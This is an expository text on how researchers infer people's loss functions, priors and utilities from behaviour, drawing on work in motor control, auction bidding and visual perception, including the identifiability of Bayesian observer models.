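Sometimes different utility functions call for exactly the same act. Suppose a plumber has to say how long a repair will take. Her best estimate depends on her posterior and on how she minds being wrong:

- If her loss is the square of the error, she should give the mean of the posterior.
- If her loss is the absolute size of the error, she should give the median. Below the median, raising the estimate is more likely to bring it closer to the truth than to take it further away, and above the median the reverse holds.
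- If she loses the same amount for any error beyond a tiny margin, she should give the mode, which is the most probable value.

When the posterior is symmetric and has a single peak, all three are the same number. If she expects the repair to take 20 minutes, give or take 5, she should say 20 under any of these losses. The same is true of any other loss that depends only on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows.

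Many models of perception assume a normally distributed prior and normally distributed sensory noise, which together give a normally distributed posterior. Because this posterior is symmetric, researchers can assume squared error for convenience and still fit the estimates well, even if the observer's losses are quite different.

The differences would show up in other decisions. Suppose the plumber can use a method that is always wrong by 2 minutes, or one that is exactly right nine times in ten but otherwise wrong by 10 minutes. The average squared errors are 4 and 10, so with squared loss she should choose the first method. The average absolute errors are 2 minutes and 1 minute, so with absolute loss she should choose the second. She should also choose the second with all-or-nothing loss, because it is usually exact.

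When the posterior is skewed, the three losses lead to different best estimates. If most repairs are quick but a few take much longer, the mode might be 10 minutes, the median 17 and the mean 20. An analyst who knows someone's posterior can then infer from an answer of 17 that she is probably not minimising squared error.

Even with a symmetric posterior, some loss functions change the best estimate. If each minute late is three times as bad for the plumber as each minute early, she should give an estimate that she has a 75% chance of beating. With a normal posterior, this is about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean. An analyst who knows the posterior will notice the shift, but one who has to infer the posterior may wrongly attribute the shift to a prior that favours longer repairs.

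### Rival objectives for reaching

When people reach for something nearby, the hand moves in a nearly straight line, and its speed rises and falls in a smooth bell shape. At least three proposed objectives predict this.

Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed in 1985 that people make the movement as smooth as possible by minimising jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The quantity to minimise is the squared jerk added up over the whole movement. For a reach that starts and ends at rest, the hand should have covered a fraction

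10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵

of the distance after a fraction τ of the time. Its speed should peak halfway through, at 1.875 times the average.

Yoji Uno, Mitsuo Kawato and Ryoji Suzuki suggested in 1989 that people instead minimise changes in torque, the turning force at the joints. For a mass moving freely along a line, minimising changes in force is the same as minimising jerk, because force is mass times acceleration, so its rate of change is mass times jerk. In a real arm, the motion of each joint affects the others, so the two objectives differ, but they still predict similar paths for many short reaches in front of the body.

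In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed a model based on accuracy, in which people choose the movement whose endpoint varies least. The model assumes that noise in the nervous system's commands to the muscles grows with the size of the command. Sudden movements need large, noisy commands, so people who only want to land on the target should also move smoothly.

A good fit may do little to distinguish such objectives. Suppose someone minimised snap, the rate at which jerk changes. A researcher who assumed minimum jerk would still account for 99.6% of the variation in the hand's position over time. In a 30 cm reach, the positions predicted by the two objectives would differ by at most about 1.1 cm. The peak speeds would differ more, at 2.19 times the average speed for minimum snap and 1.875 times for minimum jerk, so the researcher would learn more by comparing speeds than positions.

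Minimum jerk and minimum torque change can make different predictions when the forces on the arm change. A spring pulling on the hand changes the torques needed to follow a given path but not the jerk along it, so only minimum torque change predicts a new path. Uno and his colleagues found that people's paths curved when they moved against a spring. Their paths also curved when they made large movements from the side of the body to the front, for which minimum jerk predicts a straight line.

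Later experiments gave evidence against the idea that people minimise torque change. Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) had people reach while holding a robotic handle that pushed on the hand as it moved. With practice, their paths became nearly straight again, although the torques had changed. Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan (1995) altered what people saw so that their straight movements looked curved. People then bent their real movements to make the visible path straighter. Someone minimising torque change would have no reason to do this.

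Researchers can test Harris and Wolpert's endpoint account by varying how accurate a movement has to be. The account explains why people slow down for small targets, because a slower movement needs smaller commands and therefore has less noise. The other two objectives take the duration as given and don't explain the slowing. Long eye movements provide another test, because they take longer to slow down than to speed up. Minimising endpoint variance can reproduce this asymmetry, but minimum jerk always predicts a symmetrical rise and fall in speed.

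### Rival explanations for high bids

High bids in auctions have several possible explanations too. Besides being averse to risk, a bidder may misjudge her chances or simply enjoy winning.

Suppose she is risk-neutral but treats a probability p as if it were p^a. She then maximises (4b/3)^(3a) · (v − b), and her best bid is 3v/(3 + 1/a). A risk-averse bidder with exponent r = 1/a would bid the same amount. An exponent of 0.75 therefore produces the same bids as a = 4/3, which would make her treat a 51% chance of winning as 41%. Goeree and colleagues had the same problem with real bids, where the more flexible probability-weighting function they fitted was essentially equivalent to risk aversion.

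Economists more often assume that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, found a way to distinguish this pattern from risk aversion. People bid against a computer that chose its bids at random between 100 and a known ceiling of 300, 400 or 500. A risk-neutral bidder never bids more than 300, so the ceiling doesn't affect her bid. A risk-averse bidder with a high enough value bids more than 300 when the ceiling is 400 or 500, and exactly 300 when the ceiling is 300, because that bid is sure to win. Someone who weights probabilities this way should, for some values, bid less when the ceiling is higher.

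Both patterns appeared. But when Haruvy and colleagues classified the 208 participants, allowing each up to two exceptions in six pairs of bids, 102 matched neither theory and didn't simply ignore the ceiling either. Many people bid above 300 under the higher ceiling but below 300 under the lower one. The lower ceiling may have acted as an anchor and pulled their bids down.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever their attitude to risk. People still overbid, as John Kagel and Alvin Roth pointed out in their 1992 reply, so risk aversion can't be the whole explanation. Enjoyment of winning could explain the overbidding.

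Grimm and Engelmann compared the explanations in auctions where two bidders competed for two identical items. Each person placed the same value on both items and submitted a bid for each. A risk-neutral bidder should bid half her value for each item, and a risk-averse one more than half. Instead, people tended to bid high on one item and low on the other, and 58% of the lower bids were below half their value. Some said afterwards that they used the first bid to make sure of getting something and the second to make money. Grimm and Engelmann concluded that enjoyment of winning fitted best. Their version of it explains the gap between the two bids, but it also predicts that the lower bid will exceed half the value, so it can't explain most of the lower bids.

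Vernon Smith, whose auctions started the debate, explains in *Method in experiment* (2002) that economists can derive predictions from a theory's assumptions but can't deduce the assumptions from behaviour that matches those predictions.

### Parameters that absorb errors

A model with adjustable parameters can often fit behaviour well even when it leaves out a motive. Suppose a risk-neutral bidder enjoys winning as much as an extra profit of 0.053. Against the same three rivals, she should bid 0.75 · (v + 0.053), or about 0.75v + 0.04. An analyst who leaves out the enjoyment but lets the exponent r vary can choose r = 0.75 and predict bids of 0.8v. For values between 0.6 and 0.9, these predictions differ from her bids by at most 0.01. The analyst wrongly concludes that she is averse to risk, because lowering r raises the predicted bids by about as much as her enjoyment of winning raises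 the real ones.

The mistake would be clearest in bids at low values, but those are also the bids people make most carelessly. At a value of 0.2, she bids 0.19 and the analyst predicts 0.16. Either bid wins less than 2% of the time, so she has little reason to choose carefully. Cox and colleagues found that when values were low, some people bid close to zero, or bid their full value or more, apparently because they didn't take those auctions seriously.

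Cox and colleagues therefore manipulated the motive by paying some bidders a lump-sum bonus for winning and charging others a fee. The bidders faced simulated rivals whose behaviour the experimenters controlled. A bonus should raise bids at every value and a fee should lower them, and bids shifted in the predicted direction in 35 of 45 cases. This supports their model of how a reward for winning affects bids, but doesn't show how much people enjoy winning without a bonus.

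A noise parameter can also hide mistakes. Imagine eight neighbours who each take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain reaches their own fixed threshold, and never below it. Their thresholds are 15%, 25% and so on up to 85%, so three carry umbrellas on a 40% forecast and five on a 60% forecast. An analyst who sees only the totals can fit a single imaginary person with a threshold of 50% who chooses noisily, following a softmax rule. At forecasts of 20%, 30% and so on up to 80%, this person's probability of taking an umbrella is within about two percentage points of the true share.

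The imaginary person is indecisive and unlike any of the neighbours. On every 40% morning, the model gives each neighbour about a 35% chance of taking an umbrella, but the same three always take one and the other five never do. Collecting more totals or testing the model on held-out totals won't reveal this error, so the analyst has to record which neighbours take umbrellas each morning.

Averaging across bidders can also distort the inferred utility function. If half the bidders have an exponent of 1 and half have an exponent of 0.5, their average bid in the four-person auction is 80.4% of value. The exponent that fits this average is 0.73, which none of the bidders has. Cox and colleagues found that the ratio of bid to value varied significantly between winning bidders, which ruled out models where everyone shares the same utility function. They developed a model that gives each bidder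 a separate exponent.

### What a good fit has to rule out

Psychologists often treat a close fit as support for a theory. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, call this a mistake, because a good fit does not show how many results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, or whether any of them was likely to occur.

The auction model shows why all three matter. If the exponent r can take any positive value, some r will fit any single bid between zero and the bidder's value, so a perfect fit to one bid is almost no evidence for the model. A series of bids is a harder test, because the same r has to fit them all. In the four-person auction, the bids plotted against the bidder's values should lie on a straight line through zero. But noisy bids might also fit a line that misses zero, as the bids of someone who enjoys winning would.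 And if nearly every plausible bidder offers a fairly steady share of their value, we should expect a roughly straight line whether or not the model is right.

Predicting bids in a different auction gives the model more chance to fail. Suppose the analyst estimates an exponent of 0.75 from a person's bids in four-bidder auctions, then uses the same exponent to predict her bids against a single rival who bids half of his own value. If the item is worth 0.8 to her, she should bid about 0.46 if the exponent is right, 0.43 if she is risk-neutral but enjoys winning, and 0.40 if she is risk-neutral and her earlier high bids were mistakes. Her expected payoff changes little when she bids slightly too high or too low, so her bids will be noisy and the analyst will need many of them to tell these predictions apart.

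Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe answered in 2002 that theory development should begin, but not end, with good fits. They gave six examples of lasting theories that had started that way, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work on the planets. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler said the three examples from outside psychology showed good practice, because it was clear what each theory ruled out and the data could plausibly have contradicted it.

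Rodgers and Rowe have a point about where theories begin, since a researcher needs some reason to pursue one utility function rather than another, and a good fit is a sensible place to start. But Kepler's case supports Roberts and Pashler on what counts as evidence. Kepler had already abandoned an earlier model of Mars's orbit because it missed Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon.

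## Measuring a utility function instead of assuming one

Models such as minimum jerk assume a loss function, which researchers then test against people's movements. Researchers can instead estimate the loss function from behaviour. They still need assumptions, but they leave open the part of the model they most want to learn about.

Such a measurement usually has five steps:

1. Fix what is already known, such as how noisy a person's movements are and what follows from each action.
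2. Choose a family of candidate functions. This can be a formula with one or two adjustable numbers, or a curve that can take almost any shape.
3. Work out the best behaviour under each candidate. Researchers call this the forward problem.
4. Find the candidate whose best behaviour comes closest to what the person did.
5. Simulate people with known loss functions, analyse their behaviour in the same way, and check that the analysis recovers the right answers.

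### The cost of missing a target

In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (2004), Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert measured how much people mind pointing errors of different sizes. Many loss functions have the same best aim when errors are symmetrical, so Körding and Wolpert added artificial errors from a skewed distribution. In *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks with Different Noise Levels?* (2015), Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart describe a mixture of two normal distributions whose average error is zero however skewed the mixture is.

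A simplified version shows how skewed errors reveal a loss function. Suppose a cursor appears 0.5 cm to the left of where a woman points on 80% of trials, and 2 cm to the right on the other 20%. She can't predict which will happen, but she can shift her aim to the right to compensate. If she minimises squared error, she should leave her aim alone, because her average error is already zero. If she minimises absolute error, she should shift by 0.5 cm, so that four trials in five land exactly on the target. If her loss is the size of the error raised to a power k greater than 1, her best shift m satisfies

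0.8 · (0.5 − m)^(k−1) = 0.2 · (2 + m)^(k−1).

A shift of 0.22 cm therefore implies an exponent of 1.67. If the measured shift is off by 0.05 cm in either direction, the exponent comes out between 1.61 and 1.74, so the method is fairly precise.

Körding and Wolpert's participants had an average exponent of 1.67, with a standard deviation of 0.23. With that exponent, an error ten times as large is about 47 times as bad, whereas squared error would make it 100 times as bad. People were less sensitive to large errors than the usual models assume.

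Another formula described the same data well. The inverted Gaussian loss is

1 − exp(−e² / 2σ²),

where e is the error and σ sets the width of the curve. It grows like squared error when errors are small and levels off when they are large. Körding and Wolpert estimated a width of 2.03 cm, which would make an error of 12 cm hardly worse than one of 6 cm. Under the power function, the larger error is about 3.2 times as bad.

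The table gives the best shift for four loss functions in the simplified example, and again with both errors doubled.

| Loss function | Best shift, errors of 0.5 and 2 cm | Best shift, errors of 1 and 4 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Error to the power 1.67 | 0.22 cm | 0.44 cm |
| Inverted Gaussian, width 2.03 cm | 0.19 cm | 0.94 cm |
| Absolute error | 0.50 cm | 1.00 cm |

With the smaller errors, the power function and the inverted Gaussian are hard to tell apart. An analyst could discover this by simulating a person with the inverted Gaussian loss and fitting a power function to her behaviour. With the smaller errors, the fit would be perfect and the exponent would be 1.71, close to the real participants' average. With the larger errors, the exponent would be 1.32. If the analyst simulated only people with power functions, she would recover their exponents correctly but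 miss the problem. A recovery check should therefore include simulated people whose loss functions come from a different family than the one being fitted.

The errors in Körding and Wolpert's experiment reached only about 3 cm. Sensinger and colleagues repeated the measurement with errors of up to about 17 cm. Their 24 participants controlled a cursor with electrical signals from their forearm muscles and tried to follow a moving line. The researchers skewed the cursor's position by different amounts and recorded how far each person shifted to compensate. For each candidate loss function, they calculated the best shift at every level of skew and chose the parameters that best matched the shifts people actually made.

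The median exponent was 1.69, almost the same as before. The median width of the inverted Gaussian was 17.3 cm, more than eight times the earlier figure. Sensinger and colleagues concluded that the power function was the better general description, although both formulas fitted their data about equally well, and better than squared error. The stable exponent is good evidence against an inverted Gaussian of fixed width. But if people judge errors relative to those they are used to, the inverted Gaussian would widen in proportion to those errors, which would also keep the exponent stable.

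A measured loss function may also depend on what people think the task is. Sensinger and colleagues asked participants to keep the cursor on the line on average, which might have encouraged some of them to bring their average error to zero, as squared error requires. *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (2012) tested the influence of feedback directly. In two experiments, participants timed short intervals and received feedback based on a skewed measure of error. Their responses fitted a loss function of the same shape, but they might have had a skewed loss function regardless of the feedback. The researchers therefore gave another group feedback based on ordinary error. The ordinary loss function best explained the responses of four of the six people in that group, and the skewed one best explained none, so at least part of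 what the researchers had measured came from the feedback.

### The effort of resisting a push

*A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control* (Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues, 2004) measured a loss function without first choosing a formula for it. Körding was referring to this force experiment when he wrote about wrong utility functions that fit well.

Five right-handed adults held the handle of a robot that pushed on the hand in short pulses. Each pulse lasted a total time T, during which the force rose smoothly to a peak F, stayed there and then fell. On every trial, participants felt two pulses and then chose which one to feel again. The researchers told them to choose the one that required less effort.

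One pulse in each pair was a reference. The four reference pulses lasted 200, 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds, and their peak forces rose in proportion, from 4.5 to 11.2 newtons. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) The other pulse had a different ratio of duration to force. The researchers kept that ratio fixed and varied the pulse's size from trial to trial to find the size at which the participant would choose it half the time. At that size the participant was indifferent between the two pulses, so they had the same loss.

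Each of these indifference points took 40 trials. Six points and a reference pulse made up one indifference curve, which joins pulses that the participant finds equally bad. With four curves, each participant made 960 choices before the researchers knew anything about how much worse one curve was than another.

Körding and colleagues compared the curves with the predictions of three simple rules. People might minimise the total force over time (F × T), the total squared force (F² × T), or only the peak force (F). The rules disagree about how strong a longer pulse can be without becoming more costly:

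| Assumed loss | Change in force that offsets a doubling of duration | One-second pulse as costly as 4.5 N for 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| F × T | Halve it | 0.9 N |
| F² × T | Reduce it by 29% | 2.0 N |
| Peak F | None | 4.5 N |

For pulses shorter than about 150 milliseconds, longer ones had to be weaker for people to have no preference between them and shorter ones, as the first two rules predict. But beyond about 500 milliseconds, longer pulses had to be stronger. People preferred a two-second push to a one-second push that reached the same force. None of the three rules can explain this, because none of them favours a longer pulse over a shorter one of the same strength.

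Körding and colleagues suggested an explanation based on the shape of the pulses. The force took a fifth of the pulse's duration to build up, so a one-second pulse reached its peak in 200 milliseconds and a two-second pulse in 400. The slower rise gave people more time to brace the arm. If this is right, people dislike sudden pushes, and they seemed to like longer ones only because a longer push in this experiment was always less sudden. A loss function that depends only on F and T could then make bad predictions about a long push that starts abruptly.

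### Setting the scale of effort

The indifference curves only rank the pulses. To measure how much worse one curve was than another, the researchers also offered pairs of identical small pulses in quick succession. They looked for the size at which a participant was indifferent between feeling the small pulse twice and feeling a reference pulse once. They assumed that the loss from two pulses was twice the loss from one, so the small pulse had half the loss of the reference.

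Suppose the reference lasts 400 milliseconds and peaks at 9 newtons. If the loss is F × T, a pulse with half the loss and the same ratio of duration to force lasts 283 milliseconds and peaks at 6.4 newtons. If people need a larger small pulse than this to reach indifference, their loss grows faster than F × T. Körding and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = (F · T)^α

to the choices involving double pulses and found an average α of 1.1, with a standard error of 0.15.

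An exponent of 1 would be the simple F × T rule, so the rule looks about right along this line. The alternatives do worse, because force and duration rise together along the line, which makes F² × T equivalent to an α of 1.5 and peak force alone equivalent to an α of 0.5. For the same reason, the double pulses can't show whether force or duration matters. A loss that depended only on force, raised to the power 2.2, would fit them just as well, and so would one that depended only on duration. The comparison with other ratios of force to duration showed that F × T was wrong.

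The exponent also depends on the assumption about double pulses. If the second pulse is more tiring than the first, so that the pair has 2.2 times the disutility of a single pulse, the same choices imply an α of 1.25. If people partly get used to the push and the pair has only 1.8 times the disutility, α is 0.93. The researchers can't tell from the experiment which multiple is right, because they used the double pulses to define the scale.

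Other assumptions affect the result less obviously. The researchers filled in the loss function between the measured points by drawing straight lines on a logarithmic scale. They also asked people to judge effort, and someone who wanted to finish the experiment quickly might have chosen differently without that instruction. The indifference curves are more reliable, because their shape doesn't depend on how the loss for two pulses compares with the loss for one. They were similar across all five participants, though that is a small sample.

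Körding and colleagues concluded that no simple function of force and duration could easily describe the losses, and that researchers who start by hypothesising a loss function are likely to miss interesting behaviour. For example, a researcher who studied only pulses along the reference line could have fitted F × T well and missed the preference for longer pushes.

### A short formula or a free-form curve

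A free-form curve can reveal a shape nobody expected, but it takes more data to estimate, and random variation in the data can produce meaningless bumps. A formula with one or two parameters limits the possible shapes in advance, but it is easier to estimate and to compare between studies. Sensinger and colleagues, for instance, could compare their exponent directly with the one from 2004.

In *Nonparametric inference of prior probabilities from Bayes-optimal behavior*, Paninski developed a method for inferring a person's prior, without assuming its shape, when the analyst knows the likelihood and loss function. If the person gives the estimate with the lowest expected loss on each trial, each response rules out any prior under which another estimate would have had a lower expected loss. These constraints are linear in the prior's probabilities, so a computer can quickly find the priors that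 satisfy all of them. Expected loss is also linear in the losses, so the same method can infer a loss function if the prior is known.

Many priors usually satisfy the conditions, and when there are few responses, even very implausible priors explain the data fairly well. Paninski therefore added a penalty for priors that change abruptly from one value to the next. In one simulation, a person who expected most coins to be biased repeatedly estimated the chance of tails while watching a series of flips. After 150 trials, the method recovered a prior close to the real one, with one peak for coins that favour heads and another for those that favour tails.

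The penalty for abrupt changes is itself an assumption about shape. It is sensible for someone's beliefs about coins, but it could mislead an analyst inferring an archer's losses. If the archer gets a prize for hitting the target and nothing for a near miss, her loss jumps at the target's edge, and a strong penalty would turn that jump into a slope in the estimate.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by fitting a free-form curve first and then looking for a formula that fits nearly as well.

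### The prior for visual speed

Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, did this for people's beliefs about how fast things move. A faint pattern generally appears to move more slowly than a bold one at the same speed. Earlier models explained the illusion by assuming that people expect slow movement and rely on this expectation more when they can't see the pattern clearly.

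Those models assumed a normally distributed, or Gaussian, prior centred on zero speed. If the sensory noise is also normal, with a standard deviation σ that doesn't depend on speed, the best estimate of the speed is on average

true speed × P² / (P² + σ²),

where P is the standard deviation of the prior. Suppose P is 4 degrees per second, and σ is 1 for a bold pattern and 2 for a faint one. People will then perceive the bold pattern at 94% of its real speed and the faint one at 80%. The faint pattern will seem 15% slower than the bold one, whether both are crawling or racing across the screen.

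Stocker and Simoncelli tested five people. On each trial, a participant saw two moving striped patterns and chose the one that looked faster. The researchers varied the speed and contrast of the patterns and had data on 72 combinations for each participant.

Stocker and Simoncelli used the consistency of people's choices as well as the size of the illusion, because size alone couldn't separate the prior from the likelihood. A faint pattern can look equally slow to someone who strongly expects slow movement and to someone with a weaker expectation but noisier measurements. More noise increases the illusion and makes choices less consistent, while a steeper prior increases the illusion without making choices less consistent. They could therefore estimate both components by fitting every choice instead of only the average perceived speed.

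They allowed the prior to take almost any shape. For all five participants, it was highest at the slowest speed tested and fell steadily as speed increased, but much more gradually than a Gaussian. In its middle range it was close to a power law, in which doubling the speed always divides the probability by the same factor. With a Gaussian, each doubling divides the probability by a much larger factor than the one before. If the standard deviation is 4 degrees per second, a speed of 8 is about 4.5 times less probable than a speed of 4, and a speed of 16 is about 400 times less probable than a speed of 8.

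The measured prior therefore makes fast movement much less surprising than a Gaussian prior would. This helps explain why the illusion weakened at high speeds, and practically disappeared for some participants, whereas the Gaussian models predicted the same percentage effect at every speed.

The researchers compared several models of the choices. To set an upper limit on how well a model could fit, they fitted a separate curve to each of the 72 combinations, which took 144 parameters. Their free-form model fitted nearly as well with 18. The noise it recovered was roughly constant on a logarithmic scale of speed, and a simple formula could describe how it fell with contrast. A model using these two regularities needed 10 parameters and fitted only marginally worse. The Gaussian models, with two or three parameters, did significantly worse, and for one participant a Gaussian model was not much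 better than chance.

The free-form fit gave Stocker and Simoncelli good reason to adopt a simpler formula for the noise and to reject the Gaussian prior. But they chose in advance how people turn a posterior into an estimate. A change in the loss function can offset a change in the prior, so a mistake in that choice could have altered the shape of the prior they recovered.

### Fitting many loss functions quickly

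Researchers often assume normal distributions and squared error because the forward problem then has an exact formula. For most other combinations, a computer has to search for the best response to each measurement and repeat the search every time the fitting procedure tries new parameters, which can make the fit impractically slow.

In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network (a function with many adjustable weights) to solve the forward problem. The network takes a person's noisy measurement of a stimulus and the parameters of her prior, noise and loss function, and outputs the response she should aim for.

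During training, a computer picks random parameters and a random measurement, and the network produces a response. The computer then draws possible true values of the stimulus from the person's posterior, adds random variation to the response to represent an unsteady hand, and calculates the average loss. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce that loss and repeats the process. The researchers don't need to work out correct responses in advance, because the person's loss function measures how good each response is.

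Training the network for 500,000 steps took about 10 minutes. The network could then replace the slow search in an ordinary statistical fit. For a typical set of 60 trials, drawing 20,000 samples of the parameters took about 10 seconds. These samples show the likely values and how uncertain they are. A researcher who wants to try another kind of loss function can train another network.

An approximate solution could introduce errors, so Straub and colleagues tested theirs on squared error, where they knew the exact formula. They simulated 100 sets of 60 trials with different known parameters, and the network recovered these as accurately as the exact formula did. For this test they had to fix the amount of sensory noise at its true value, because even the exact formula couldn't separate it from the width of the prior.

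They then simulated people who minded overshooting a target more than undershooting it. Such people tend to fall short, but so do people who expect the target to be nearer than it is. The fit could not separate the two causes well. When the researchers fixed either the prior's mean or the asymmetry of the loss at its true value, their estimate of the other improved. The same difficulty appeared with a related loss function for which they had an exact solution, so the network did not cause it. Varying the amount of sensory noise can help separate a prior from a loss function.

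Straub and colleagues also fitted seven kinds of loss function to data from three experiments with real people, and described one participant from each. A person throwing bean bags overshot near targets and undershot far ones, as someone would if they expected targets at middling distances. An asymmetric loss function fitted this person's throws slightly better than the others did. For a person sliding a simulated puck, the data didn't distinguish between the loss functions. For a person trying to produce a given force, the best fit combined absolute error with a cost for effort. The prior inferred for this last person varied greatly with the choice of loss function, so a researcher who assumed squared error might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the person's beliefs.

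### Squared error in older experiments

Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025), in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, applied the method to whole groups of participants. They reanalysed the three experiments above and two others, in which people reproduced time intervals or distances they had travelled by bicycle. They gave each participant separate parameters but assumed that everyone in a task had the same kind of loss function. They then estimated how well each kind would predict trials left out of the fit.

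Asymmetric loss functions fit best in all five tasks, and in four of them the best function included a cost for effort. The same group extended the work in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026). Again, the best description of every dataset was an asymmetric function, not squared error, and most of the best functions included effort. In most tasks, people's inferred priors matched the stimuli they had seen, and people usually relied more on their senses than on their priors.

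Saving effort is a plausible missing motive. Throwing a bean bag further takes more work, and people may accept a slightly larger error to avoid some of it. But the evidence is weaker in the force and puck tasks, where the group-level estimates of effort and the prior's mean were very uncertain. In the force task, the 2025 analysis found that people expected stronger forces than the experiment contained. Expecting strong forces should make people push harder, while wanting to save effort should make them push less hard, so an error in estimating one could offset an error in estimating the other.

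The case for asymmetry also depends on the assumed noise. The 2025 analysis used log-normal distributions, in which the spread is proportional to the size of the stimulus or response and large overshoots are more common than equally large undershoots. With such noise, someone who knows exactly where a target is and minimises squared error should aim short of it, by about 6% if the spread is about 20%.

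Suppose her errors are symmetrical and equally spread at every distance, and she minimises squared error. She then aims straight at the target. An analyst who assumes log-normal noise expects her to aim 6% short, and may conclude from her longer aim that she minds undershooting more than overshooting. If she throws at several distances, the analyst can catch this mistake by checking whether her throws spread out more as the target gets further away. A smaller error in the assumed noise would be harder to notice and could still produce a small asymmetry in the inferred loss. Accepting the asymmetric functions as an explanation of people's behaviour therefore requires separate evidence about their noise.

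## Designing observations that separate utility from belief

To tell whether a belief or a utility function explains someone's behaviour, the analyst needs a situation where the two explanations make different predictions. In experiments on perception, researchers can create one by varying how clearly people see or hear.

### A model with an unknown encoding, prior and loss

Acerbi and colleagues showed that an observer's prior, likelihood and loss function can offset one another. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out which experiments remove this ambiguity. They consider tasks in which people report a single quantity, such as the tilt of a line. A stimulus s produces an internal measurement

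x = F(s) + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The function F is the encoding. The observer combines the measurement with her prior and reports the estimate ŝ that minimises the expected value of |ŝ − s|^p. An exponent p of 2 gives squared error, and an exponent of 1 gives absolute error. As p approaches 0, all errors become equally bad and the best estimate is the mode. The analyst doesn't know F, σ, p or the prior at the start, and lets F and the prior take any smooth shape.

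Where F is steep, neighbouring stimuli produce clearly different measurements, so the observer can tell them apart. The Fisher information measures how finely she can do this:

J(s) = (F′(s) / σ)².

The square root of J is the reciprocal of the noise, measured in the stimulus's units. If the noise near vertical is 5 degrees of tilt, √J is 0.2 per degree and J is 0.04 per square degree.

### What one noise level reveals

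An analyst can recover J without knowing the prior or the loss function. Suppose people see lines tilted at 45 and 46 degrees many times and report the angle each time. When the analyst pairs random reports of the two lines, the report for the 46-degree line is larger in 54% of pairs. Under any prior and any of these loss functions, a larger measurement leads to a larger estimate, so the reports are in the wrong order exactly when the measurements were. Hahn and colleagues prove that, when noise is low, √J is 2√π times the rate at which this proportion rises as the lines move apart. Here it rises from 0.50 for identical lines to 0.54 for lines one degree apart, so √J is about 0.14 per degree and the noise is about 7 degrees.

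The prior and the loss function show up in the observer's average error, or bias. When noise is low, it is approximately

bias(s) = (1/J) · [(log prior)′ − ((p + 2)/4) · (log J)′],

where the primes denote slopes. Hahn and colleagues give this formula for squared error, and the same approximation yields the version for other exponents. The first term in the brackets pulls estimates towards stimuli the observer expects. The other pushes them away from stimuli she sees precisely. After a measurement near vertical, for example, her posterior has a longer tail on the side towards the diagonal, where she sees less well. A higher exponent makes her worry more about large errors, so she moves her estimate further towards the tail.

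If the analyst knows p, the bias reveals the slope of the prior and therefore its shape. If not, a change in the prior can cancel a change in the exponent. Raising p from p₁ to p₂ leaves the bias unchanged if the prior changes to

prior₂(s) ∝ prior₁(s) · J(s)^((p₂ − p₁)/4).

For all-or-nothing loss, the formula needs a p of −1 instead of 0.

A hypothetical observer sees near-vertical lines twice as precisely as diagonal ones, so J is four times as large for the near-vertical lines. She minimises squared error and considers all tilts equally likely. The table shows the prior an analyst would infer for her under various assumed loss functions.

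| Assumed loss | Inferred probability of a near-vertical line, relative to a diagonal one |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.35 |
| Absolute error | 0.71 |
| Squared error | 1 |
| Error to the power 4 | 2 |
| Error to the power 8 | 8 |

At low noise, every row predicts nearly the same reports. From these reports, one analyst might conclude that the person making them expects diagonal lines almost three times as often as vertical ones, and another that she expects vertical lines eight times as often as diagonal ones.

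If the observer sees all stimuli equally precisely, the ambiguity disappears for the prior, though not for the loss. J is then constant, and multiplying the prior by a constant doesn't change its shape. But when noise is low, her posteriors are nearly symmetric, so her estimates carry almost no information about p.

### Adding a second noise level

Experimenters can make perception noisier by showing a stimulus more briefly or at lower contrast. Hahn and colleagues prove that reports at two different low noise levels identify the encoding, the prior and the exponent in almost all models of this kind. The analyst doesn't need to know how noisy either condition is, but the proof requires the encoding to have the same shape in both.

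This works because the bias formula is only an approximation, and its errors grow faster than the bias itself as noise increases. These errors depend on the loss function, so a prior that compensates almost perfectly at low noise usually fails at higher noise. If the formula were exact, the same prior would compensate at every noise level, because doubling σ quadruples the bias in every row of the table.

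This also explains why, in simulations, two noise levels helped most when one was low and the other high. Hahn and colleagues simulated experiments with between 2,000 and 40,000 trials. With a single noise level, even 40,000 trials were not always enough to identify the loss function. Spreading the same trials over four noise levels could help more than doubling the number of trials. When people compare two noisy stimuli instead of reporting one, the proof requires three noise levels, and early simulations suggest that the experiment may need more trials.

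"Almost all" here means that if someone draws a prior and an encoding at random, independently of each other, the probability of getting an unidentifiable model is zero. Real observers may not resemble independent draws. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, for example, the nervous system encodes common stimuli most precisely, which would tie the encoding to how often stimuli occur in the world. We therefore can't infer from the theorem how often real observers are among the exceptions.

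### Judging the tilt of a pattern

Hahn and colleagues tested their predictions on data that de Gardelle, Kouider and Sackur published in 2010. People saw tilted striped patterns for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds and then reproduced the tilt.

The inferred encoding had nearly the same shape at each exposure time, with the finest discrimination near horizontal and vertical. It also resembled the thresholds that a separate experiment had measured by asking people to tell tilts apart. This is good evidence that the method recovers the encoding, because those thresholds don't depend on the fitted model.

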